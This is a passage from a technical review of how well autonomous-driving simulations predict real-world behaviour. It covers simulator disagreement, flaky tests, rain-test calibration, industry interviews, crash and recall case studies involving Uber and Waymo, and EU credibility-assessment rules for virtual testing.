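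Cui and colleagues also aligned the curves in time before comparing them, by stretching and compressing the time axis. This stops harmless differences in pace between two runs from counting as errors, but it can also remove a real delay, so a car that brakes half a second late may match perfectly. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the timing of the control actions separately.

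In another of Cui and colleagues' tests, three real and three virtual cars crossed an intersection under software that coordinated them. One real car slowed slightly more gently than it had in simulation. This triggered an emergency reaction in another car, which stopped in the middle of the intersection. All six cars crossed safely, but in the motorway system an unexpected stop like this would violate the goal against unwanted braking.

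### Why matching curves and images can lead to different verdicts

A test's verdict depends on the threshold as well as the measurement. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving an area and another entering it. A test might count as uncritical if this time exceeds 1.5 seconds. With that threshold, a simulated value of 1.6 seconds and a real value of 1.4 seconds give different verdicts, even though they are close. Values of 6 seconds in simulation and 3 seconds in reality would both count as uncritical, despite the much larger difference.

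The cut-in from the SIL example shows the effect on braking. The motorway system drives at 130 km/h, and the other car, doing 100, pulls in 7 metres ahead. The system then brakes at 8 m/s². If it reacts after 0.30 seconds, the gap shrinks by

8.33 × 0.30 + 8.33² / (2 × 8) = 6.84 metres

and 16 centimetres remain. If it reacts after 0.35 seconds, the gap would have to shrink by 7.26 metres, and the cars touch. On a graph the two runs would be hard to tell apart until the moment of contact. At an initial gap of 30 metres, the same 50 milliseconds would make no difference to the verdict.

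Visual similarity is also an unreliable guide to how the software will behave. A rendered image can match a photograph in 99 per cent of its pixels but lack a pedestrian, while one that looks artificial can still lead the software to brake at the right time. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that researchers have to show that a difference in the image changes the car's behaviour, and that the change in behaviour alters the test verdict. They recommend changing one thing at a time, such as the brightness or the sensor delay, to find out how large an error has to be before the verdict changes.

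*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares virtual and physical versions of tests for regulated driver-assistance functions, with the aim of approving vehicles entirely by simulation. For approval, agreement near the pass limit matters more than high correlation over a whole drive.

Some simulation results cannot be compared with real driving. When a safety driver takes over, Cui and colleagues' platform continues the drive in simulation to test whether the software would have handled the situation. In one case, the safety driver let an oncoming car pass before turning left. In the continued simulation, the software turned first and the oncoming car slowed down for it. That outcome depends on the simulated driver yielding, and nobody can check whether the real driver would have done the same.

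### When simulators disagree with one another

If the reality gap were small, two good simulators should give nearly the same results. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg and colleagues repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two physics-based simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to see how the choice of simulator affects the outcome. The results differed between the two. Even with the same scenario, each simulator uses its own models of tyres, pedestrians and light.

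Later researchers tried to make use of this disagreement. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators that test the same lane-keeping software. The method prioritizes failures that occur in both. Together, the siblings predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, the predictions were checked against a third simulation, a digital twin of a small-scale car, so the study does not show that the method predicts failures of a real car.

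Combining simulators also involves a trade-off. Suppose each one misses 10 per cent of the tests that would fail on the road and reports a failure in 30 per cent of those that would pass. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures missed | Safe tests reported as failures |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator alone | 10% | 30% |
| Both simulators must report it | 19% | 9% |
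| One report of the two is enough | 1% | 51% |

Requiring agreement reduces the work spent on false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed failures. A team searching for software bugs may accept that. The last rule is better for a safety case, although half of the safe tests would then need further review.

It is optimistic to assume that two simulators' errors are independent. If both overestimate grip on a wet road, they will produce the same error, and their agreement will add no evidence that the result is correct. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats agreement between simulators as a sign that a failure is repeatable. That is reasonable, but a failure that is repeatable in simulation may still not occur on the road.

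### When a simulator disagrees with itself

Repeated runs of the same simulated test can give different verdicts, although engineers usually assume they won't. Amini, Naseri and Nejati examined such "flaky" simulators in a 2024 study. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues later found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky.

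*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names the physics calculation, image rendering and concurrency as causes of flaky test executions. With concurrency, several programs run at once and may exchange data in a different order each time. For example, if the simulator sends an image every 50 milliseconds, the driving software on a busy computer may receive one image too late and react to the next one instead. In the cut-in at 7 metres, this delay alone turns a pass into a collision.

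The driving software can also make repeated simulations differ. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, but the car's path still varied across five runs of the same test. They attributed this to Apollo, the driving software, or to its connection to the simulator. The simulated runs were much closer to one another than to the track run. On a measure of the greatest deviation in position and time, they differed from the track run by 5 to 11 and from each other by 1 to 4.

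Engineers can make the simulator wait for the driving software at every step. This removes one cause of inconsistent results, but it also removes the software's real timing, which they then have to test on the HIL rig. Where results still vary, they have to repeat the test. If a test fails in 20 per cent of runs, a team needs 14 runs to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, because the probability that all 14 pass is 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.044.

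Discarding flaky tests, as some teams do, is risky because a test near the limit of what the system can handle is especially likely to vary. Fremont and colleagues suggest that large variation may indicate undesirable sensitivity in the driving software. The nightly report should therefore list such a test as "failed in 3 of 14 runs" instead of leaving it out.

### Rain, cameras and radar

Comparisons of sensing need a reliable reference, and for rain even that is difficult to obtain. Natural rain does not fall on schedule, so test sites spray water from nozzles. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two such sites, CARISSMA in Germany and PAVIN in France:

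| Site | Intensity set (mm per hour) | Intensity measured (mm per hour) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A camera that passes "at 50 millimetres per hour" was therefore tested at 31 millimetres per hour at one site and 39 at the other. If engineers then adjust a computer model of rain to match such a test, the model will contain the same error.

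Artificial rain should match natural rain in drop size and speed as well as in the amount of water. Xia and colleagues compared the size and speed of sprayed drops with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They measured 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that the rain varied across it. The two paths through the area that they judged most suitable corresponded to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour. They also corrected their ratings using 728 samples of lidar perception of targets in real rain.

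Earlier experiments show why drop size and distribution matter. In one, a lidar received fewer points from a target as the spray grew stronger, but the number partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The researchers attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops. In another, the echoes grew weaker while the number of points hardly changed. Rain generally affected radar less than it affected cameras and lidar.

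Xia and colleagues' method is a clear improvement on reporting the pump setting, but it still rests on a small set of experiments, and its perception data come only from lidar. A car at 130 km/h would cross the 7.2-metre area in 0.2 seconds, so the results are useful for testing stationary or slow sensors but not a complete emergency stop.

Among studies of other sensing problems, Lambertenghi and colleagues count 56 on camera perception alone, 23 on lidar and 10 on radar. Bamminger, Li and colleagues describe a good way to isolate the sensor in *Evaluation of Perception Sensor Model Performance in Simulation based on Experimental Findings*. They record a real drive on a proving ground, reproduce the recorded movements in simulation, and evaluate virtual sensors on the same drive, so differences in traffic cannot explain differences in the sensor data.

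Average detection rates can hide differences between real and simulated results. A camera program may find 95 of 100 vehicles in real images and also 95 in simulated copies. If it misses a different five in each set, the results differ for ten vehicles. For the motorway system, the comparison should therefore pair each real object with its simulated copy and include steel gantries and overturned lorries, which are too rare to affect an average.

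### Scenes rebuilt by neural rendering

Engineers can make simulated camera images more realistic by building the scene from photographs. In neural rendering, they train a three-dimensional representation of the scene until it reproduces the images from a recorded drive. A program can then calculate what a camera would see from a slightly different position, which an ordinary recording cannot supply. This makes closed-loop tests with realistic images possible.

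In Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, six studies use neural rendering to reduce the gap between simulation and real driving. Another 14 use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and 12 use generative adversarial networks, usually to make simulated images look more realistic.

Researchers often judge such images by their similarity to real ones, commonly by leaving some recorded images out of the training and checking how well the program reproduces them. But those images come from the path the recording car took. If the motorway system swerves two metres to the left, it needs a view that no camera recorded. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that matching a recording is not evidence of accuracy once the tested car leaves the recorded path. They suggest examining new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, and whether camera, lidar and radar data remain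 consistent with one another.

A better test would be to drive the same road twice along different paths. Engineers could build the scene from the first drive and use it to predict the images from the second. They should then run the driving software on both the predicted and the real images, because a blurred brake light may affect the software more than a blurred tree.

### How much evidence there is for each function

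Simulation agrees best with real driving on speed and steering in ordinary manoeuvres, such as following another car or changing lanes, when sensing is ideal or simple. An OEM can reasonably use a checked SIL simulation to compare two versions of its cruise control. The evidence of agreement is much weaker for perception in unusual light, for several cars reacting to one another, and for any test whose result is close to its limit. The motorway system is most likely to need its emergency brake in these situations.

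The samples are small even where simulation and real driving agree well. Cui and colleagues tested five types of scenario, and Fremont and colleagues tested one. Fremont's team also chose its seven test cases deliberately, so its error rates do not apply to pedestrian crossings in general. Published studies may also give too favourable a picture. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their survey may underrepresent unsuccessful approaches and unpublished industrial work. Four in five of the studies they examined offer no public code, data or other material that outsiders could use to repeat the work.

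The formula n ≈ 3 / F, which gave the test distances for fatal crashes, also gives the number of pairs needed. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of simulated passes would fail on the track, a team has to repeat about 300 randomly chosen passes there without a failure. Fremont's team needed eight people for half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for around 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take about six and a half days, including set-up, for one scenario and one software version. That is practical for the most important scenarios, but not for every one in the catalogue.

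Statistics can make the real tests go further. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method named Sim2Val, which uses control variates, a standard technique for correcting an estimate with the help of a related quantity. An engineer might want to know the average smallest gap in real cut-ins. In its textbook form, the estimate is

ȳ − β(x̄ₚ − x̄ₐ)

where ȳ is the average gap in the real tests, x̄ₚ is the average in simulated copies of the same tests, and x̄ₐ is the average in a much larger set of simulated tests. The factor β expresses how strongly the real gaps change with the simulated ones. If the real tests happened to include unusually easy cut-ins, x̄ₚ will be larger than x̄ₐ, and the formula lowers the estimate.

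With a very large number of simulated tests, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between real and simulated results across many different tests. If r is 0.9, 100 real tests are as informative as about 530 without simulation, but if r is 0.5, they are only as informative as about 133. Cui and colleagues measured their correlation of 0.99 along trajectories, so it cannot be used as r. The real tests also have to be a random sample of the larger set, so an engineer who drives only the cut-ins that looked interesting in simulation loses this advantage.

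## Evidence from engineering practice, crashes and road records

Most teams cannot repeat on a track 300 tests that the software passed in simulation for every scenario in their catalogue, so they put the software on real roads before they know how often its simulated passes are wrong. They limit the possible harm by introducing it in stages.

### From the simulator to the road

Waymo requires a formal decision, called a readiness determination, for four kinds of change: a new software version, a major hardware change, a new operating mode and a significant expansion of the operational design domain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that the step from test drives with a trained driver to driverless operation gets the most detailed examination.

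*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run a candidate release through concrete scenarios in SIL tests and record collisions and the risk of serious injury in each. They compare the combined result with acceptance criteria based on a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. They can also compare it with the results of Waymo's other methods, which may lead the company to reduce the scope or scale of driverless operation.

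Before deployment, a passed software-in-the-loop (SIL) test is a prediction. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predicted values until deployment. This is sensible, but it only helps if someone later compares the predictions with what happened.

For a first public drive with a trained test driver, the team has to show that the software and the driver are safe together, which is easier than showing that the software is safe alone. Two guidance documents deal with such trials. SAE's J3018 covers prototypes with a test driver on board, and PAS 1881, from the British Standards Institution, calls for a safety case from the organisers. Both also cover matters outside the software, such as the route and the driver's training.

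In the motorway system, the test driver protects much better against missed braking than against false braking. If the system fails to brake for slower traffic, an alert driver may notice in time. But a person needs roughly a second to react to hard braking without cause, and the fault tolerant time interval for that hazard in the earlier example is 400 milliseconds. The supplier should therefore complete its rig tests of false braking requests, including the one at low voltage, before the first public drive. It can continue to gather evidence about cut-ins during the drives.

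A plan for the motorway system might look like this:

| Step | Who can intervene | Possible entry criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Test driver | No unexplained failure in the 500 nightly SIL scenarios; the driver can override every command |
| Public motorway | Test driver | TC-311 and TC-311b passed on the rig; the closest simulated cut-ins repeated on the track |
| Small customer fleet, dry weather only | Customer, after a request to take over | An agreed distance without an unexplained intervention |
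| Full operational design domain | Customer, after a request to take over | Hard braking in the small fleet no more frequent than the simulation predicted |

Such plans often contain mileage targets. One engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described staggered releases of this kind, while another found it hard to say how much road driving is enough. It is hard because a target of a few million miles can reveal only frequent problems. The American company Aurora reported about three million miles of supervised driving with its automated lorries before it began driverless runs in Texas in 2025, about one per cent of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatal crashes.

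Test drivers also complicate the count, because they intervene before a crash can happen. Waymo handles this by simulating how the drive would have continued without the intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained drivers and 65,000 with no one at the wheel. It lists 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation. More than half of the listed contacts therefore depend on a model of how the other road users would have reacted. Leaving out the simulated contacts would have been worse, because it would have credited the software with the test drivers' skill.

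One of Song and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers rarely share comparable performance results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. A safety report can show that a company has a process and which criteria it uses, but readers don't learn how many candidate releases failed, or how narrowly the accepted one passed, unless the company chooses to disclose it.

### What engineers report about their own simulators

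Interviews can reveal some practices that companies leave out of their safety reports, because researchers promise the engineers anonymity. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2021) combines interviews with a survey. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) examines how companies find and use dangerous situations. A 2026 study by Song and colleagues focuses on how engineers decide they have tested enough.

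| Study | People | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 10 interviewed | 10 companies |
| Lou and colleagues, survey | 100 complete answers to 1,978 invitations | 54% research institutes, 36% technology companies, 7% carmakers |
| Song, Engström and Runeson | 13 interviewed | 7 companies in Sweden |
| Song and colleagues | 9 interviewed | 9 companies in 6 countries |

In the survey, 87 per cent of participants used simulation and 57 per cent tested in the real world. Only 8 per cent reported more than 100,000 kilometres of road testing. These figures are weak evidence about the car industry, because only seven of the hundred participants worked for a traditional carmaker and very few of those invited replied. The participants' reasons for using simulation are more useful. They simulate to try situations too dangerous or expensive to stage, and to check each software change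 without loading it into a car.

About half of the survey participants measured the system's delay in real-world tests. Lou and colleagues found that engineers consider delay less in simulators, which have no hardware delay.

Road drives also reveal conditions missing from the scenario catalogue. One engineer told Lou and colleagues that the system had trouble distinguishing lane lines at sunset on Californian motorways, which the earlier scenario tests had not led the team to expect. A team can simulate such a condition once it is known, but writing scenarios takes effort. A simple cut-in needs 258 lines in the OpenSCENARIO format, and 65 per cent of the survey participants found the existing tools cumbersome. Staging scenarios on a proving ground often takes longer still, with two interviewees estimating two weeks to a month.

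#### Searching for dangerous situations

Researchers have published many methods that search automatically for failures, such as the one Awasthi and colleagues tested on lane changes. Very few of the 13 engineers in Sweden described using them, although all who did were positive. They gave two main reasons for caution. The searches usually leave out hardware properties such as sensor quality, so they find weaknesses in planning but miss those in perception. They also produce situations that hardly ever occur, so the team has to work out which ones deserve attention.

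One company waits until the system is mature before searching for critical scenarios, because early versions fail even in simple traffic. Its engineers said they judge from experience where one stage ends and the next begins. Waiting saves effort, but if a late search shows that the radar and the camera miss the same vehicles, the company may have to change sensors it has already chosen.

Another engineer described working in the opposite direction, from road data to tests, on an automatic emergency braking system. The company recorded hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving, defined hazardous events such as false full braking, searched the recordings for everything that triggered them, and turned the triggers into test cases. Such recordings provide the evidence that the motorway system needs for steel gantries, because they contain real radar reflections. They are much weaker evidence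 of how often hazardous events occur, because driving 300,000 kilometres at 100 km/h takes 3,000 hours, only one per cent of the test time in the earlier SOTIF example.

Some engineers also mentioned a "shadow" function, in which new software runs in a car on the road and receives all the sensor data but controls nothing. Engineers compare its decisions with those of the software controlling the car, or of the human driver. They can find out, for example, that the new software would have braked for a gantry, without endangering anyone. But a shadow test is open-loop and has the same limits as a replay.

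#### When the tests are enough

Song and colleagues found no common rule for when to stop testing. The nine engineers referred to requirements, coverage, collision rates, certification results and comparisons with human drivers. Two relied partly on experience where the boundary was unclear, and two said that time and resources influenced how much they tested. None could name an established method for deciding whether scenarios were realistic and complete enough. ISO 26262 expects a written rationale for such choices, and an assessor would not accept a lack of time as one.

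The engineers judged simulators by purpose, as Steimle and colleagues recommend. One interviewee described a problem unrelated to the simulated road. Developers train a neural network on large computers and then compress it for the car, for example by storing its numbers with fewer digits, and the compressed version can behave differently. If the original recognises a distant lorry with a confidence of 0.52 and the threshold is 0.50, a small rounding error can make the compressed version miss it. SIL tests of the original network don't reveal such differences, so engineers have to repeat them with the version that goes into the car.

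Several companies had trouble with failures that occurred once and could not be reproduced, and Song and colleagues report no effective general remedy. If a test bench records every message with its exact time, engineers can at least replay the recorded messages.

All these studies rely on what people said in interviews. Seven of the nine engineers in the 2026 study came from the researchers' own contacts, and the Swedish sample also began with previous collaborators. Engineers may describe the process as it should be, or know only one department's part of it. The interviews are good evidence that a problem exists somewhere in the industry, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

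### A truck maker's check of its simulation

Reisgys's dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Glaubwürdigkeit und Einsatz des szenariobasierten X-in-the-Loop-Tests für Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, comes closer to measurement. Reisgys worked inside a series development project for driver assistance at Daimler Truck. Today's assistance systems already need several million kilometres of real tests, and trucks make testing harder because they come in many configurations, with sensors at different heights.

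Reisgys considered three places for scenario-based simulation in the project: the analysis of software requirements, the verification of software units, and the qualification test of the complete software. The last proved the most suitable. The central question there is which scenarios can stay in simulation and which have to go to the track. The answer comes from a credibility assessment for each concrete scenario, with up to three steps, depending on how much confidence the test requires:

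1. **Prediction.** Engineers describe the uncertainty in three parts of the simulation and run the scenario many times with randomly drawn values. This gives a distribution of verdicts. In the cut-in at 7 metres, for instance, a reaction time that varies evenly between 0.28 and 0.36 seconds would make about half of the runs fail, so a single pass would mean very little.
2. **Plausibility check.** They compare individual simulated and real runs, using both the pass/fail criteria and measures of how far the two runs differ.
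3. **Validation.** They repeat the scenario in both environments and compare the distributions of results with the Barnard test, a statistical test for small samples.

The method also accounts for uncertainty in the real test, which many comparisons neglect. This matters because the same test case could end safely or unsafely in Fremont and colleagues' track runs.

Small samples limit the third step. Suppose a system passes a scenario in all five simulated runs but fails it in two of five runs on the track. If both environments had the same pass rate, a difference at least this large could arise by chance in up to 19 per cent of such comparisons, so the Barnard test would find no significant difference. A team should not take this as evidence that the simulation agrees with the track, because five runs in each are too few to tell.

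Reisgys applied the assessment to SIL data for seven concrete scenarios. Seven are enough to try out a procedure in a real project, with its deadlines and existing simulator, but too few to estimate what share of a truck maker's scenarios could stay in simulation. The system also only assists the driver, who remains responsible.

### A crash that no test case described

Crash investigators, unlike interviewers, can demand logs and design documents. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and its test driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

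The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before acting. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking. The motorway system's two safety goals conflict in the same way.

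Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active and varied the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three. Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data to a revised version of its software, which would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

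Volvo's result is more informative because it covers 20 variations. A replay of one recorded drive is an easy test for software that engineers have just changed with that drive in mind. Neither result shows how often the revised system would brake unnecessarily, which is the problem the delay was meant to address. To check that, Uber would have had to run the new software on many hours of uneventful driving.

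A simulator could have shown the fault before the crash, using a simple scenario with one pedestrian, one bicycle, a dark road and no crosswalk. But testers working from the requirements would have had no reason to include that scenario, because the requirements did not provide for such a pedestrian. The system also had a test driver as a safeguard, and the NTSB criticised Uber's supervision of its test drivers. If an entry criterion relies on an attentive driver, it needs separate evidence that drivers stay attentive.

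### A new prediction method and an old courtesy

In the best documented recent case, which involved no injury, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses in autumn 2025 and then drove on while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop arms were extended. American drivers have to stop for such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the investigation.

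NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Waymo had long ago programmed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and illegally move off to clear the way, even though both functions worked as their programmers had intended.

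| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and write a correction |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the correction outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it in stages, "following successful validation" |
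| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall report does not describe that validation or the tests that the August release had passed. A reasonable test might still miss the defect. If an engineer writes the pass criterion as "the car stops for the bus" and ends the run at standstill, every run passes. The criterion has to be "the car remains stationary until the bus withdraws its stop arm", and the run has to last long enough for a car with the defect to start moving again.

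In December, Waymo believed its recent software changes were sufficient to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student had crossed in front of the car moments earlier.

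The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the correction complete. NHTSA now wants to find out whether the correction failed or other causes remained.

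The incident of 12 January points to at least one other cause. According to the preliminary findings summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The car then passed the bus illegally. A SIL test that contains only the driving software cannot reproduce this exchange. If a car can request help from people, the tests have to include their possible answers, including wrong ones, and their response times.

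Waymo also faced a statistical problem when it validated the correction. To show that the remaining causes make a car pass fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 simulated encounters without a violation (n ≈ 3 / F). The simulated buses, lights and remote staff would have to vary as the real ones do in Austin.

### Recalls that restrict where the cars drive

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems, the earliest produced in March 2022.

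The sensors had worked, so engineers could have found this problem without realistic simulated water. An object list with the entry "flooded lane, possibly impassable" would have been enough if someone had written a requirement to stop. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

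Shrinking the operational design domain was a good immediate response because the company then had to show only that the cars would stay away from such roads, which is much easier than showing that they can judge the depth of water. But how well the restriction works depends on the quality of the weather data and maps.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second recall suggests that the June remedy did not cover every way a road can be closed. Cones, barriers, parked police cars and a waving officer may each signal a closure, so a scenario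 catalogue has to contain all of them.

Recalls are a biased sample of a simulator's failures because they include only defects that simulation missed and somebody noticed on the road. Defects that simulation caught before release leave no public trace, and neither do those that have not yet been triggered in traffic. Waymo has many recalls partly because it drives so much, records every drive and files reports even when nobody is hurt. A carmaker whose customers own the cars may learn of similar defects much later. The number of recalls therefore does not measure how good a company's simulation is, but each recall supplies a test case that every other developer can use.

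### Reconstructed deaths and real crash rates

Waymo has also used simulation to test how its system would have performed in human drivers' crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company's cars were operating. They replaced one of the drivers in each crash with Waymo's software. Where possible, they did this for each side in turn, which gave 91 simulations.

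In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of these crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three were unchanged, and in each of them another vehicle struck the simulated car from behind.

The 52 are less impressive than they look because many fatal crashes begin with a driver who speeds, runs a red light or is drunk. A program that follows the traffic rules removes that cause without needing any skill in avoiding a collision. The 39 are a harder test, but they also depend more on the reconstruction, since an error of half a second in the other car's arrival can decide whether a collision occurs.

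Real crash rates are now available for comparison. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, again mostly from Waymo, examined driverless trips up to January 2025. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 99 per cent). The fleet has since driven several times as far.

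These figures point in the same direction as the simulated ones but don't confirm them, because the two studies measure different things. A road record in which Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers would, however, have discredited the reconstructions.

| | Reconstructions | Road record |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Fatal crashes of human drivers | All driverless miles |
| Place | Chandler | Several American cities |
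| Outcome | Whether a known crash still happens | Crashes per mile, mostly without deaths |
| New kinds of crash | Cannot appear | Included |
| Main source of error | Reconstruction and simulator | Human benchmark and small numbers of severe crashes |

The fourth row matters most. For example, human drivers might cause 100 fatal crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, an automated system might avoid 90 of those crashes but cause 15 of a kind that people rarely cause, such as driving into floodwater. A study of reconstructed human crashes would find a 90 per cent reduction, but the true reduction would be 75 per cent. Improving the simulator would not correct this error, because the 15 new crashes are not in the police files the study starts from.

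The road record also has weaknesses. Police never hear of many minor crashes involving human drivers, so researchers must estimate the human benchmark, and their choice of estimate affects the comparison. Waymo's employees carried out much of the analysis, although NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles and outsiders can check the counts. A fleet average also covers many software releases. The cars that passed school buses in autumn 2025 added safe miles to the record elsewhere, and because none of them hit anyone while passing the buses, the defect did not affect the crash rate.

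A direct check of the simulation would be narrower than either study. Before deploying a release in a city, the company would publish how many crashes of each type its simulator predicts per million miles there. After a year, it would compare these predictions with the release's actual crash rates. Software changes so often that few releases stay on the road that long, but minor contacts and hard braking are common enough to compare within weeks. Waymo already treats its acceptance criteria as predictions, so it presumably has most of the figures.

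## When regulators and rating bodies accept virtual tests

An authority has to decide whether to approve a new automated car before the first sale, so it can't yet check the simulator's predictions against crash rates. Its evidence also comes mostly from the manufacturer. It therefore examines the simulation as well as the test results. This examination, called a credibility assessment, documents whether the simulation is good enough for a stated use. It goes further than the tool evaluation in ISO 26262, which a team can complete without comparing the simulated road with a real one.

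### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

The EU has had binding rules on credibility assessment since 2022, in Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426. These rules are part of type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles used for transport within a predefined area, trips between fixed start and end points ("hub-to-hub"), and automated valet parking.

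In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* replaced one figure and one paragraph in Annex III and added an annex on valet parking. It did not change Part 4, whose 2022 wording therefore still applies in the version consolidated on 24 March 2026.

The motorway system from the earlier examples falls outside this regulation because it can return control to a person while the car is moving. Suppose instead that the OEM uses the same brakes and software in a driverless car that carries passengers along a fixed motorway route.

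The OEM cannot get this car approved through simulation alone. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. In one of them, the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. In another, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. These two tests match the motorway system's two conflicting safety goals, but they cover only a few situations. The OEM also has to demonstrate that the car remains under control in untested conditions that can occur on the route, and much of that evidence will come from simulation.

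Part 4 names five properties that make a simulation credible. The examples are illustrative:

| Property | What the assessor needs to know | Example: emergency stops on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the risks of using it | It covers wet asphalt but not standing water |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces the target data | Braking distances are within 5 per cent of measured ones |
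| Correctness | How sound and robust its data and algorithms are | A shorter time step gives almost the same distance |
| Usability | What training and experience it demands | Users know the range in which the tyre model is valid |
| Fitness for purpose | How well it suits the operational design domain and the assessment | The route has wet bends, so straight stops are not enough |

The assessment ends with an "envelope", the range of situations in which the OEM may use the simulation as evidence. The regulation sets no general accuracy limit, so the OEM chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. This is reasonable, because a 5 per cent error in the braking distance is harmless if the car stops 40 metres before the lorry but could mean a collision if the margin is only two metres. However, it also makes the strictness of the assessment depend on how hard the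 authority questions the OEM's reasons.

### The evidence in the simulation handbook

The OEM collects its evidence in a "simulation handbook", which it delivers with the matching simulation release and keeps up to date for as long as it uses the simulation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on the assessment.

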